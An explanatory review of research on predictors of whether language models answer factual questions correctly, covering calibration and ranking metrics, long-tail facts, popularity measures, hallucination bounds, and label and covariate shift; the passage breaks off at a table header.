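# Do Language Models' Knowledge Predictors Hold Up on Rare Facts?

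## What a knowledge-awareness predictor is and how it is judged

A knowledge-awareness predictor is any score that estimates whether a language model will answer a factual question correctly, or whether an answer it has already given is correct. Some predictors are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Others, such as the probability the model assigned to its own words, are produced with the output and need no extra computation. Predictors are useful because language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, which makes errors hard to spot from the text alone.

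Large models seldom get Albert Einstein's date of birth wrong, because many documents mention it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) tested a less widely documented birthday, that of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, to give the date only if it knew it. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

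For Einstein, the user needs a score high enough to put the date in a document without checking it, and for Kalai, a score low enough to prompt a search or an "I don't know". How low depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kalai and colleagues propose test instructions that set a penalty for mistakes: answer only if you are more than *t* confident, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong one. At *t* = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so an answer with a 95% chance of being right is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points on average, and an answer with a 60% chance is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points. Anyone who applies such a rule needs the stated probabilities to be accurate. Someone who has time to check one answer in ten only needs the answers most likely to be wrong to get the lowest scores.

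### The task

A model answers a question, and a grader compares the answer with a reference and labels it 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The predictor's score forecasts that label. The model's base accuracy on a group of questions is the share of its answers labeled 1.

The label depends on how answers are graded and how many are graded per question. *Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as correct if it contains the reference answer. This rule is convenient, but it marks a correct answer wrong if the wording differs. A model that always picks its most probable next token gives one answer and one label per question. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) instead samples 30 answers per question from the model and uses the fraction correct as the target,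 so 20 correct answers give a target of two thirds. Either way, a predictor forecasts success, which is only a stand-in for knowledge. In an example the 2022 paper credits to the researcher Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 succeeds about three times in four by picking integers at random.

### Predictors that use only the question

Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to output the "probability that I know", or P(IK). They added an extra output, called a value head, to the language model and fine-tuned the whole network so that the head's value matched the fraction of correct answers. The value is taken at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the question, before any answer is present. They concede in a footnote that such a head could be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether this particular model can answer it.

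A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer computes, without changing the model itself. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built a very simple one. They recorded one layer's activations at the last token of each question and averaged them separately for the questions the model went on to answer correctly and incorrectly. They then subtracted the average for incorrect answers from the average for correct ones to get a direction, *w*. For a new question with activations *h*, the score is (*h* − *μ*) · *w* / ‖*w*‖, where *μ* is the midpoint between the averages. The score measures how far the activations lie from that midpoint in the direction of the average for correct answers.

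On questions about birth years, Mistral 7B's highest-scoring correct answers were about Charles Darwin and Einstein. Its lowest-scoring correct answers were about the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith, so a correct answer can get a low score. A wrong answer can also get a high score. The model's birth year for A. A. Milne was ten years off, but it got one of the highest scores among the wrong answers.

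This score can be any number, positive or negative, so it can't be read as a probability. Many other probes add a constant and apply a logistic function, which gives a number between 0 and 1. That number looks like a probability, but whether it is one still has to be tested.

### Predictors that use the answer

Once the model has answered, the score that takes the least compute is the probability of the answer's tokens. Longer answers have lower probabilities because more terms are multiplied, so *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) takes the *n*-th root of the product for an answer of *n* tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36, and the cube root is 0.71. The weakness of this score is that it measures the probability of one particular wording. A model can be certain that the answer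 is Washington and still split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington".

Measuring agreement in meaning among repeated answers keeps differences in wording from affecting the confidence score. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, draw several answers to the same question, use a second model to group those that mean the same, and in the simplest version take each group's share as its confidence. If seven answers out of ten mean "Shylock", the confidence in Shylock is 0.7. This requires generating ten answers instead of one, and the grouping can be wrong. The second model often failed to match "20" with "twenty" until Lamb and colleagues converted all numbers to digits.

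Ordinary users directly see only the confidence that a model expresses in words. The model may give a number next to its answer, or it may hedge with "probably" or "might". Tao and colleagues use another language model to turn such hedges into a number. Researchers can also ask for the number before the model answers, which makes this a question-only predictor.

Finally, a probe can read the activations at the end of the answer. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) fits one probe there and another at the end of the question. A small local model can then skip an attempt that would probably fail if the score before the answer is low, or withhold its answer and pass the question to a person if the score afterwards is low. With reasoning models, a probe can also read the activations between the written reasoning and the final answer, as in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi,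 Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

A predictor with access to the answer usually does better than one that uses only the question, though sometimes by very little. Ni and colleagues turned probe scores into yes-or-no verdicts and counted how often the verdicts matched the outcome. For Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, a set built from Google searches, they matched 73.8% of the time when the probe used the question alone and 74.7% when it used the last token of the answer. But the model got only 27.5% of these questions right, so always predicting "no" would have matched 72.5% of the time. For the older Llama 2 7B on the multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU, the match rate rose from 62.9% to 68.1%, compared with 57.8% for always predicting "no". Counting matches is a poor way to judge a predictor when the model is mostly wrong, as it usually is on rare facts.

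### Whether the stated probabilities are true

A predictor is well calibrated when its probabilities match how often the answers are right. If it gives each of ten answers a probability of 0.8 and eight are right, it is calibrated on them. If only six are right, it is overconfident by 0.2.

In this report, overconfidence on a stated group of questions is the mean predicted probability minus the accuracy, when that difference is positive. Ni and colleagues instead use the word for the share of questions where the verdict was "yes" and the answer was wrong. The difference in means is easy to compute, but it lets overestimates and underestimates cancel. Suppose a predictor gives 0.9 to ten answers, of which seven are right, and 0.3 to ten others, of which five are right. The mean prediction and the accuracy are both 0.6, even though the predictions are 0.2 too high for the first ten answers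 and 0.2 too low for the others.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is meant to detect this. It groups answers into bins by score, then averages the absolute gap between mean score and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. In the example it is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.2. The result depends somewhat on how the bins are chosen. Tao and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put the same number of predictions in each bin. Lamb and colleagues also prefer equal numbers, because accuracy is noisy in a bin with few answers. Because ECE uses absolute gaps, a large value does not by itself show overconfidence.

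Predictors can differ widely in calibration even on the same answers. Xi and colleagues tested the reasoning model Qwen3-14B on trivia questions like those used to train its probe, and it answered 72.9% correctly. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.178, mostly from overconfidence, while the probe had an ECE of 0.015.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each answer's predicted probability and its label, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It needs no bins. A right answer given a probability of 0.8 contributes 0.04 and a wrong answer given the same probability contributes 0.64, so the mean for the two is 0.34. Lower is better, and a constant prediction of 0.5 always scores 0.25. The score improves both when probabilities match actual accuracy more closely and when they better separate easy questions from hard ones. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty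 in Language Models* (2026) uses it as the main measure for that reason.

The Brier score also depends on the model's base accuracy, so it is misleading for comparing one predictor's performance on popular and rare facts. If the model is right 70% of the time on a group of questions, a predictor that gives 0.7 to every question has a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. In a group where the model is right 10% of the time, a constant 0.1 scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The second, lower score looks much better, although neither predictor distinguishes between questions. Brier scores are still safe for comparing two predictors on the same answers.

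### Whether right answers rank above wrong ones

Discrimination is a score's ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' absolute values. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. For example, if two correct answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four correct-wrong pairs are in the right order (0.6 against 0.7 is the exception), so the AUROC is 0.75. A score with no information has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1.

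AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all four scores leaves it at 0.75, even though the probabilities they express change. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues could therefore use AUROC to evaluate a score that is not a probability.

Lamb and colleagues use two answers, one wrong and one right, to show how much a predictor's calibration and discrimination can differ. If both answers get 0.5, the mean prediction equals the accuracy, so calibration is perfect, but the AUROC is only 0.5. If the wrong answer gets 0.9 and the right one 0.99, the ranking is perfect and the AUROC is 1, but the mean prediction is 0.945 against an accuracy of 0.5, an overconfidence of 0.445. The Brier score is also worse, at 0.405 compared with 0.25 for the constant prediction. Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. Someone with labelled answers can map 0.99 to a high probability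 and 0.9 to a low one while preserving their order, but no remapping can separate two answers that have the same score.

Tao and colleagues found the same separation in 80 real models. On a hard multiple-choice test, ECE and AUROC were close to uncorrelated across the models, most clearly when the confidence came from hedging words. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) interprets ECE together with AUROC and the Brier score because a confidence score that barely discriminates can still have a low ECE.

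AUROC also depends on which answers are compared. Xi and colleagues pooled ten answers to each of many questions, and their probe ranked the pooled answers well. When they compared only right and wrong answers to the same question, the AUROC for Qwen3-14B fell to 0.650. The probe mostly picked up which questions the model could answer, and little about which answer to trust. Knowing which questions a model can answer may be enough for someone deciding whether to rely on it at all for a given fact.

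### Why the training questions matter

All the trained predictors above need questions with known answers, and quiz questions are plentiful. Kadavath, Moreno Cencerrado, Xi and their colleagues all trained on questions from *TriviaQA* (2017), which trivia enthusiasts wrote. A quiz writer picks facts that somebody might plausibly know. Sets from other origins lean the same way: *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) reports that popular subjects often dominate common question sets, Natural Questions among them. (Popularity here means a measurable stand-in for how often a subject appears in text.)

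A probe's predicted probabilities depend on how often the model was right in the training set. A logistic probe has a constant term, and ordinary fitting sets it so that the average prediction on the training questions equals the share the model got right. If that share is 73%, the predictions average 73%, and each one is higher or lower depending on the activations. Researchers can also change the share by choosing which answers to train on. Ni and colleagues trained on 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers to avoid an imbalance, which fits the probabilities to a model that is right half the time.

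The choice of questions also affects the ranking, because the direction that separates right from wrong answers in a set of quiz questions picks up anything that correlates with success in that set, including topic and phrasing. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a classifier on a numerical summary of the question's text, with no access to the model's activations. On held-out TriviaQA questions, it reached AUROCs between 0.759 and 0.852 and beat the probe for five of the six models. Since the question's text alone can produce a good result on trivia, such a result is weak evidence that a predictor has found anything about the model's own knowledge.

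Suppose 90% of the training questions are about well-known people, for whom the model answers correctly 80% of the time, and 10% are about obscure people, for whom it answers correctly 20% of the time. A predictor that cannot tell the two groups apart learns to give every question a score of 0.74, the model's overall accuracy. Its ECE over the whole set is zero, but a user who asks about obscure people gets scores that are 0.54 too high on average.

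## Popular and rare facts, and how accuracy falls between them

How popular a fact is depends on what one counts. Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, city of birth, Florence). A question gives the subject and the relation, and the object is the answer. One can count how often the subject, the answer, or the two together appear in text.

These counts can differ widely for the same fact. Suppose an obscure notary was also born in Florence. The answer is as popular as it was for Dante, but the subject is rare, and perhaps two documents mention both. If a model answers "Florence", it may have learned the fact from those two documents, or it may have guessed a famous Italian city. The count for the pair is closest to what the model had a chance to learn, but computing it requires the right answer. A user deciding whether to trust an answer knows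 only the subject and the relation.

By any count, a few entities are very popular (the head) and a great many are rare (the tail). In English Wikipedia, 13,000 entities have more than 1,000 incoming links and about 3.2 million have ten or fewer. Researchers have not agreed on where the tail begins. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) treat low frequency as necessary but not sufficient for knowledge to count as long-tail, and they distinguish linguistic, cultural, specialist and temporal kinds. For example, facts about a festival that everyone in one country knows can be tail facts for a model trained mostly on English.

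### What the usual measures count

The most common measure of a subject's popularity is its monthly page views on Wikipedia. Mallen and colleagues chose it for *When Not to Trust Language Models* because page views are easy to collect, while counting entities across billions of words of training text takes far more work and is often noisy. Counting was also impossible for GPT-3 because OpenAI had not released the training data. But page views measure how often people read about a subject, not how often it appears in the text a model learns from. A television series can send millions of readers to a short article about a minor historical figure. Views also change from month to month, so a count taken after a model's training may not match the subject's popularity when its training data was collected.

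One advantage of links between Wikipedia articles is that writers create them. EntityQuestions, an earlier set of questions about entities, used these links to sample its facts. However, Wikipedia's guidelines call for linking only the first mention of an entity in an article, so an article that mentions someone fifty times counts the same as one that mentions them in passing.

Another measure of popularity is the number of Wikipedia language editions that have an article on the entity. This reflects international fame, but bots have written many articles about villages and species in some editions, and ten articles in other languages add little to an English training set. None of the experiments below uses this count, so it is unclear how well it tracks accuracy.

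Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia, stores facts as statements with a subject, relation and object. The number of statements about an entity is another easily computed measure of its popularity, but it reflects how much structured data people and import scripts have entered. An asteroid can have many catalogue numbers and orbital measurements but hardly any prose written about it.

Counting in real training data avoids these detours, but it still requires deciding which words refer to which entity. "Buffalo" can mean a city, an American football team or an animal. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) compared simple name matching with their own method, which identifies the entity each mention refers to. As they retrieved more passages per entity, the share that was about that entity fell to 84% for exact matches of the standard name, and to 27% when they ignored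 capitals and added nicknames. With their own method, it stayed above 97%.

When a model's training data is secret, researchers can count documents in a public collection of text instead. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents relevant to trivia questions in five public collections. The counts from any two collections had a rank correlation between 0.87 and 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one large collection is usually rare in the others.

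### Rare entities and rare relations

A popularity measure that counts only the subject gives every question about that subject the same score. This hides tail relations, the kinds of fact that text seldom states even about famous people. The table separates rarity of the subject from rarity of the relation, using the former German chancellor Angela Merkel and the Canadian football player Jerome Messam as examples.

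| | Common relation | Tail relation |
|---|---|---|
| **Famous entity** | When was Angela Merkel born? Very many documents give the date. | In which district of Hamburg was Angela Merkel born? Few documents mention it, although her page views are high. |
| **Obscure entity** | When was Jerome Messam born? Few documents give the date, but sports databases and his Wikipedia article do. | In which district of his home town was Jerome Messam born? Possibly no document says. |

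Messam was born on 2 April 1985, but one model tested in *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) gave 20 February 1984. A predictor based on page views would rate that question as risky but not the one about Merkel's district, so a test that varies only the popularity of entities can miss errors on rare facts about popular entities.

### PopQA

The PopQA dataset made popularity a standard variable. Mallen and colleagues drew facts at random from Wikidata, covering 16 relations such as occupation, director and country, and turned them into about 14,000 questions using one template per relation. The version on Hugging Face lists page views separately for the subject and the answer, so later users can study the popularity of either.

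The ten models tested were current at the time, and ranged from 1.3 billion parameters up to OpenAI's GPT-3, which answered 35% of all the questions correctly. GPT-3 answered 19% correctly on the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, which implies roughly 41% on the other 10,000. GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters answered 15% and 16% of the same 4,000 questions correctly. Larger models did better than smaller ones mostly on subjects with more than 10,000 views a month, and hardly any better on the rest.

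Accuracy tended to rise with popularity, but the link was loose. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was about 0.4 for the stronger GPT-3 version and about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo. Page views can help predict a model's accuracy on a group of questions fairly well, but they are little help in predicting whether it will answer a particular question correctly.

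Guessing partly explains why the link between popularity and accuracy is loose. On "country" questions the models did well at every level of popularity, because a person's or place's name often indicates the country. For relations with few possible answers, they tended to give the most common one, such as red for a colour. On questions about authors and film directors, where names help less, accuracy was low and rose with popularity, most clearly in the larger models. Accuracy on a relation therefore depends on both how often text states it and how easy it is to guess. Some of the 19% accuracy on rare subjects probably comes from guessing.

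### Counting documents that mention both

In the same year, Kandpal and colleagues used software to identify entities in 2.1 terabytes of training text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For each question in TriviaQA and Natural Questions, they then counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

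The counts are rough. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 matching documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. They also discarded questions with no matching document, assuming the software had made a mistake, so their curve leaves out facts that really were absent from the training text.

Still, the pair count captured information that single counts did not. Across all questions, accuracy also rose with the popularity of the subject alone and of the answer alone. But among questions where fewer than five documents mentioned both, neither single count correlated with accuracy. Single counts seem to predict accuracy mostly because popular entities appear alongside other entities more often.

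Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder by giving human annotators the relevant Wikipedia text. The annotators did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which rules out convoluted questions as the cause of models' lower accuracy on rare facts. The test can't show how hard the facts are to remember, because the annotators could look them up in the text.

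They also ran an experiment in which they trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of web text. They then picked 100 trivia questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of any of them, and trained a second model on the rest. The deletions removed about 30% of C4. Accuracy dropped a lot on questions that had had many documents, but little on questions that had had few, since the first model had already failed most of those. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which makes it slightly worse at everything, but that seems unlikely to explain why the drop grew with the number of documents deleted per question.

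The two 2022 papers differ on how much larger models help with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that larger BLOOM models did steadily better on questions from Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, but the improvement was so slow that matching humans would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters. That figure comes from extending a straight line almost seven orders of magnitude beyond their largest model, so it illustrates the slow improvement but is not a forecast. Mallen and colleagues saw almost no improvement on their least popular questions, most likely because they sampled facts at random from Wikidata, which gave them rarer facts than those in trivia and search questions.

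### Models whose training mentions can be counted

Gottesman and colleagues removed much of the guesswork by training their own models on text they had fully labelled. They marked some 400 million mentions of 7.3 million entities in English Wikipedia (about 3.6 billion tokens), including indirect mentions such as "the team" or "his hometown". They then trained 12 models with up to 1 billion parameters and recorded which passages each model processed at which step.

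On PopQA, accuracy correlated more strongly with the number of passages that mention both subject and answer than with page views or the number of passages that mention either one alone. The same held for three outside models of similar size, which had trained on much more than Wikipedia. The LMEnt model got 66% of questions right when subject and answer appeared together often, but only 7.4% of PopQA overall, because most PopQA questions concern pairs that rarely appear together. SmolLM, with 1.7 billion parameters and far more training text, got 73% on the frequent pairs and 14.9% overall.

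Because all the LMEnt models were trained on the same text, comparing them by size is cleaner than it was in 2022. Larger models did better on pairs that occurred in at least 100 passages, but hardly better on rarer pairs. This agrees with Mallen and colleagues, but the largest LMEnt model is tiny by current standards, so the results don't show where the threshold lies for a model a thousand times its size.

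Even here, frequency did not fully determine which facts the model knew. Gottesman and colleagues checked the 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and found that it learned some facts that had occurred ten times or fewer and forgot some that had occurred more than 1,000 times. Wording may also matter. Among frequent pairs, the facts the model got right had appeared slightly more often with both entities named explicitly rather than referred to as "he" or "the 47th president".

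### Accuracy by popularity in 2026

The most recent figures by popularity come from a different kind of test. Giordano and Razniewski give a model the name of an entity and ask it to list all the facts it can about that entity, rather than asking for particular facts. The model writes each one as a subject, relation and object. Another model then compares the list with reference text from the entity's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. Precision is the share of listed statements that the reference text supports, and recall is the share of facts in the reference text that the list covers.

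In June 2026 they ran this test on three groups of 200 entities, sorted by the number of Wikidata statements:

| Model | Measure | Fewer than 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
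| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Each figure comes from a sample of 500 facts, so its standard error is about 0.02. GPT-5.4's loss of precision is therefore probably real, while the small changes for Llama 4 Scout could be noise. The lowest group also leaves out the most obscure entities, because Giordano and Razniewski included only those with at least ten Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters.

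GPT-5.4 is more precise about less popular entities because it selects which facts to list, and precision covers only those. The prompt tells it to return an empty list for an unfamiliar subject, and suggests 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and as few as five or ten for others. Suppose the model has learned five of 20 facts about an obscure person and 12 of 20 about a famous one. If it lists those five plus two wrong guesses for the obscure person, its precision is 5/7, or 0.71. If it lists those 12 plus six wrong guesses for the famous one, its precision is 12/18, or 0.67. But if it had to answer a question about each of the 20 facts, it would get about 25% right for the obscure person and 60% for the famous one.

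Another experiment in *Beyond Questions* shows this trade-off between precision and recall within one model on the same 500 entities. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6 returned empty lists for 90 entities and short lists for the rest, with 71% precision and 17% recall. At high effort, it returned only 15 empty lists and wrote about twice as many statements per entity. Precision fell to 54% and recall rose to 31%.

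Models differ in how readily they limit their answers when they know little, which would explain why DeepSeek V3.2 shows the opposite slope. A model that still makes many statements about subjects it barely knows will be least precise on those subjects. Giordano and Razniewski also asked the models about 100 things that don't exist, such as the "Gulf of Varennes". GPT-5.4 made up 213 statements about 22 of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 made up 1,944 about 43.

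The limited reference text probably also lowers precision. In the main experiment, with 20 models, the judge found 44% of statements neither supported nor contradicted, and only 7% contradicted. Many of the statements that lower precision are therefore unconfirmed rather than shown to be false. Twenty web pages cover a smaller share of what people have written about a celebrity than about a village church, so a true but minor statement about the celebrity is more likely to go unconfirmed.

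For a knowledge-awareness predictor, the relevant measure is accuracy on questions someone else chose. Recall is a closer guide to that than precision, and in two of the three models it was clearly higher for the most popular group. High precision on rare entities means that the model chose its statements well, but it has no such choice when a user asks the question.

### Facts that appear only once

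Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give a statistical reason to expect errors on rare facts even after training on error-free text. Suppose 1,000 training documents each state one true fact, and 200 of them state a fact that appears in no other document. If you hide one document at random, there is a 20% chance that its fact is missing from the rest. By the same logic, the next new document will state an unseen fact about 20% of the time.

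This is the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass. *Innovation* (2026), which works in the same framework, defines the missing mass as the total probability of all statements absent from the training set.

Now take a model that imitates this text well. Kalai and Vempala call it calibrated if, roughly, the statements it generates with a given probability make up the same share of real text. About a fifth of what such a model produces will then be statements it never saw. Nothing in the training data shows which unseen statements are true, and false ones usually outnumber true ones by a huge margin, so almost all of that fifth will be false. Their simplest bound holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

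error rate ≥ (facts seen once)/*n* − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts)/(possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of training documents. With a million documents, the last term is only 0.007. The term before it is negligible when there are millions of plausible falsehoods for every truth, as with claims about who ate what for lunch, where and why. But birthdays have only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the term is 300/364, or 0.82, which makes the bound almost uninformative.

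Kalai and colleagues fixed this in 2025 by relating text generation to a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. They test on an equal mix of true statements and random errors, and turn any language model into a classifier by accepting every statement whose probability exceeds one divided by the number of possible errors. They prove that the model's error rate when it generates text is at least twice its error rate as a classifier, minus the ratio of valid statements to errors, minus a measure of miscalibration. For birthdays, that ratio is now 1/364, about 0.003. No classifier can do much better than chance on birthdays absent from the training data, so a model that generates them is wrong nearly every time. In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, a base model, one that has had no further training after learning to predict text, should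 get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. This version also covers prompts and "I don't know" answers, which the 2023 analysis left out.

The argument relies on several simplifying assumptions. The 2023 version assumes that documents are drawn independently, that each contains at most one fact and no errors, and that no unseen statement is much more likely than the rest. It also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so knowing some tells you nothing about the others. This fits birthdays better than nationalities, which a name may suggest. Learnable patterns would reduce the model's errors, but errors in the training text would increase them.

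Calibration is the assumption most open to challenge in practice. Kalai and Vempala stress that errors are not inevitable, because later training can make a model less calibrated in their sense and more truthful. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors.

The argument also covers only the rarest facts, since Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear more than once. Yet BLOOM answered only about a quarter of trivia questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both the subject and the answer. Even if half of those documents were irrelevant, most such facts appeared more than once. Something else must explain why accuracy keeps rising between ten documents and 10,000. Badhe and colleagues point to training, where a rare fact produces only a few small adjustments to the model and later text can overwrite them. Kalai and Vempala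 mention limited capacity as another possible cause.

The argument is also compatible with a predictor that works on rare facts. Calibration here describes how often a model generates each statement, not a score attached to an answer. Kalai and Vempala see no conflict between the argument and the finding that a model's own probabilities or activations can reveal many of its errors. For example, a model can be wrong about most obscure birthdays while a good predictor gives nearly all of those answers a low score.

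## When a fall in accuracy makes a predictor overconfident

Because models are wrong more often about rare facts, it is tempting to conclude that a predictor fitted on popular facts must be overconfident on rare ones. But the predictor's scores might fall as well, and if they fell as far as accuracy, the mean prediction would still be right. The conclusion needs three premises:

1. The model is less accurate on rare facts than on popular ones.
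2. The predictor's mean score falls by less than the model's accuracy.
3. The predictor was not underconfident on popular facts.

People who make this argument often leave out the point about popular facts. If underconfidence counts as negative overconfidence, the arithmetic is:

overconfidence on rare facts = overconfidence on popular facts + fall in accuracy − fall in mean score

Suppose accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.80 while the mean score falls only from 0.75 to 0.72. The predictor is still underconfident by 0.08, because its mean score started 0.20 below its accuracy.

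The fall in accuracy itself is well established. How far the scores fall depends on what else changes between popular and rare facts.

### Label shift

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical clinic that trains a program in August to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the program flags 5% of patients. More people are ill, but pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August. This is an example of label shift, in which the share of each label changes but cases with the same label look the same as before. Any fixed program's outputs therefore also keep the same distribution within each label. For a knowledge-awareness predictor, the labels are "correct" and "wrong". Under label shift, correct answers get the same mix of scores on rare facts as on popular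 ones, and so do wrong answers, but a larger share of the answers on rare facts are wrong.

In a simple example, a predictor gives each answer one of two scores, high or low. On popular facts, the model is right 80% of the time, and the predictor gives the high score to 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 720 correct and 60 wrong ones get the high score, so an answer with that score has a 720/780 = 0.923 chance of being right. The other 80 correct and 140 wrong answers get the low score, so their chance is 80/220 = 0.364. If the predictor states these two probabilities, it is perfectly calibrated on popular facts.

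If accuracy falls to 0.2 on rare facts, 200 of 1,000 answers are correct and 800 are wrong. The high score still goes to 90% of the correct answers (180) and 30% of the wrong ones (240), but only 180/420 = 0.429 of the answers with that score are correct. Of the answers with the low score, 20/580 = 0.034 are correct. The predictor still assigns probabilities of 0.923 and 0.364, which average 0.60 over these answers, so it is overconfident by 0.40.

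The AUROC is 0.80 on both sets of facts. A random correct answer outranks a random wrong one with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and ties with it with probability 0.34. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.63 + 0.34/2 = 0.80. It doesn't depend on how many answers are correct, so anyone who monitors only the AUROC will not notice that the predictor's probabilities have become wrong. Under the scoring rule with a 90% threshold and a 9-point penalty for mistakes, someone who relies on those probabilities and answers whenever the score is high gains an average of 0.23 points per answer on popular facts but loses 4.7 per answer on rare ones.

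A high score is three times as common among correct answers as among wrong ones, so it triples the odds that an answer is right. On popular facts it raises the odds from 4 to 1 to 12 to 1, and on rare facts from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4. The score is equally strong evidence in both cases, but the predictor's stated probabilities are still based on the starting odds for popular facts. Someone who knows the model's accuracy on rare facts can therefore recompute them.

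Under label shift, the mean score of an imperfect predictor always falls by less than accuracy. In the example, the mean score is 0.87 for correct answers and 0.53 for wrong ones, so replacing a correct answer with a wrong one lowers the sum of the scores by only 0.34 on average. When accuracy falls by 0.6, the mean score therefore falls by 0.6 × 0.34, or about 0.2. The two would fall equally only if the mean score were 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, which requires a perfect predictor. So if the shift from popular to rare facts is pure label shift, a predictor that was calibrated on popular facts will be overconfident on rare ones unless it is perfect.

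### Covariate shift

Covariate shift changes how often each score occurs but not the chance that an answer with that score is right. Suppose only 10% of answers about rare facts get the high score. Accuracy is then 0.1 × 0.923 + 0.9 × 0.364 = 0.42, and the mean prediction is also 0.42. The model's accuracy has nearly halved, but the predictor is still perfectly calibrated.

However, the predictor now ranks answers less well. Out of 1,000 answers, about 420 are correct, but 327 of those now get the same low score as nearly all the wrong ones, which lowers the AUROC to 0.60. The predictor's probabilities are still calibrated, unlike under label shift, which made them miscalibrated but left the ranking intact.

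Covariate shift can lower accuracy no further than 0.364, the accuracy if every answer got the low score. If the model is right 20% of the time, a predictor that never goes below 0.364 must be overconfident by at least 0.164, however it assigns its scores. In general, overconfidence on a group of questions is at least the predictor's lowest output minus the accuracy on that group. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, point out the same limit in quizzes for people. With two possible answers, the confidence scale starts at 50%, so people who get at most half the questions right can't come out as underconfident.

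A logistic probe can give scores arbitrarily close to zero, but this helps only if it does so when accuracy is very low. For the small model that got 7.4% of PopQA right, the probe's scores on those questions would have to average 0.074 to match the model's accuracy. Fitting a probe on trivia that the model mostly answers correctly does little to train it to give scores that low.

We can't easily tell in advance which shift rare facts will produce. Lipton and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that label shift suits problems where the label causes the features, as a disease causes a cough, and covariate shift suits problems where the features cause the label. Correctness fits neither description well, because what the model has learned affects both its activations and its answer. Label shift would hold if rare and popular facts produced the same activations when the model has learned them, and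 also when it fails. Covariate shift would hold if the score reflected everything about rarity that affects the chance of a correct answer.

### When more wrong answers get high scores

The shift may satisfy neither assumption. Wrong answers about rare facts could get high scores more often than wrong answers about popular ones, perhaps because the model recognises a name without having learned the fact. Suppose accuracy stays at 0.2 and the high score still goes to 90% of correct answers, but now also goes to 50% of wrong answers instead of 30%. Out of 1,000 answers, 180 correct and 400 wrong ones then get the high score, so an answer with that score has only a 0.31 chance of being right. The AUROC falls to 0.70 and overconfidence rises to 0.49.

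| | Popular facts | Rare facts: label shift | Rare facts: covariate shift | Rare facts: more wrong answers score high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
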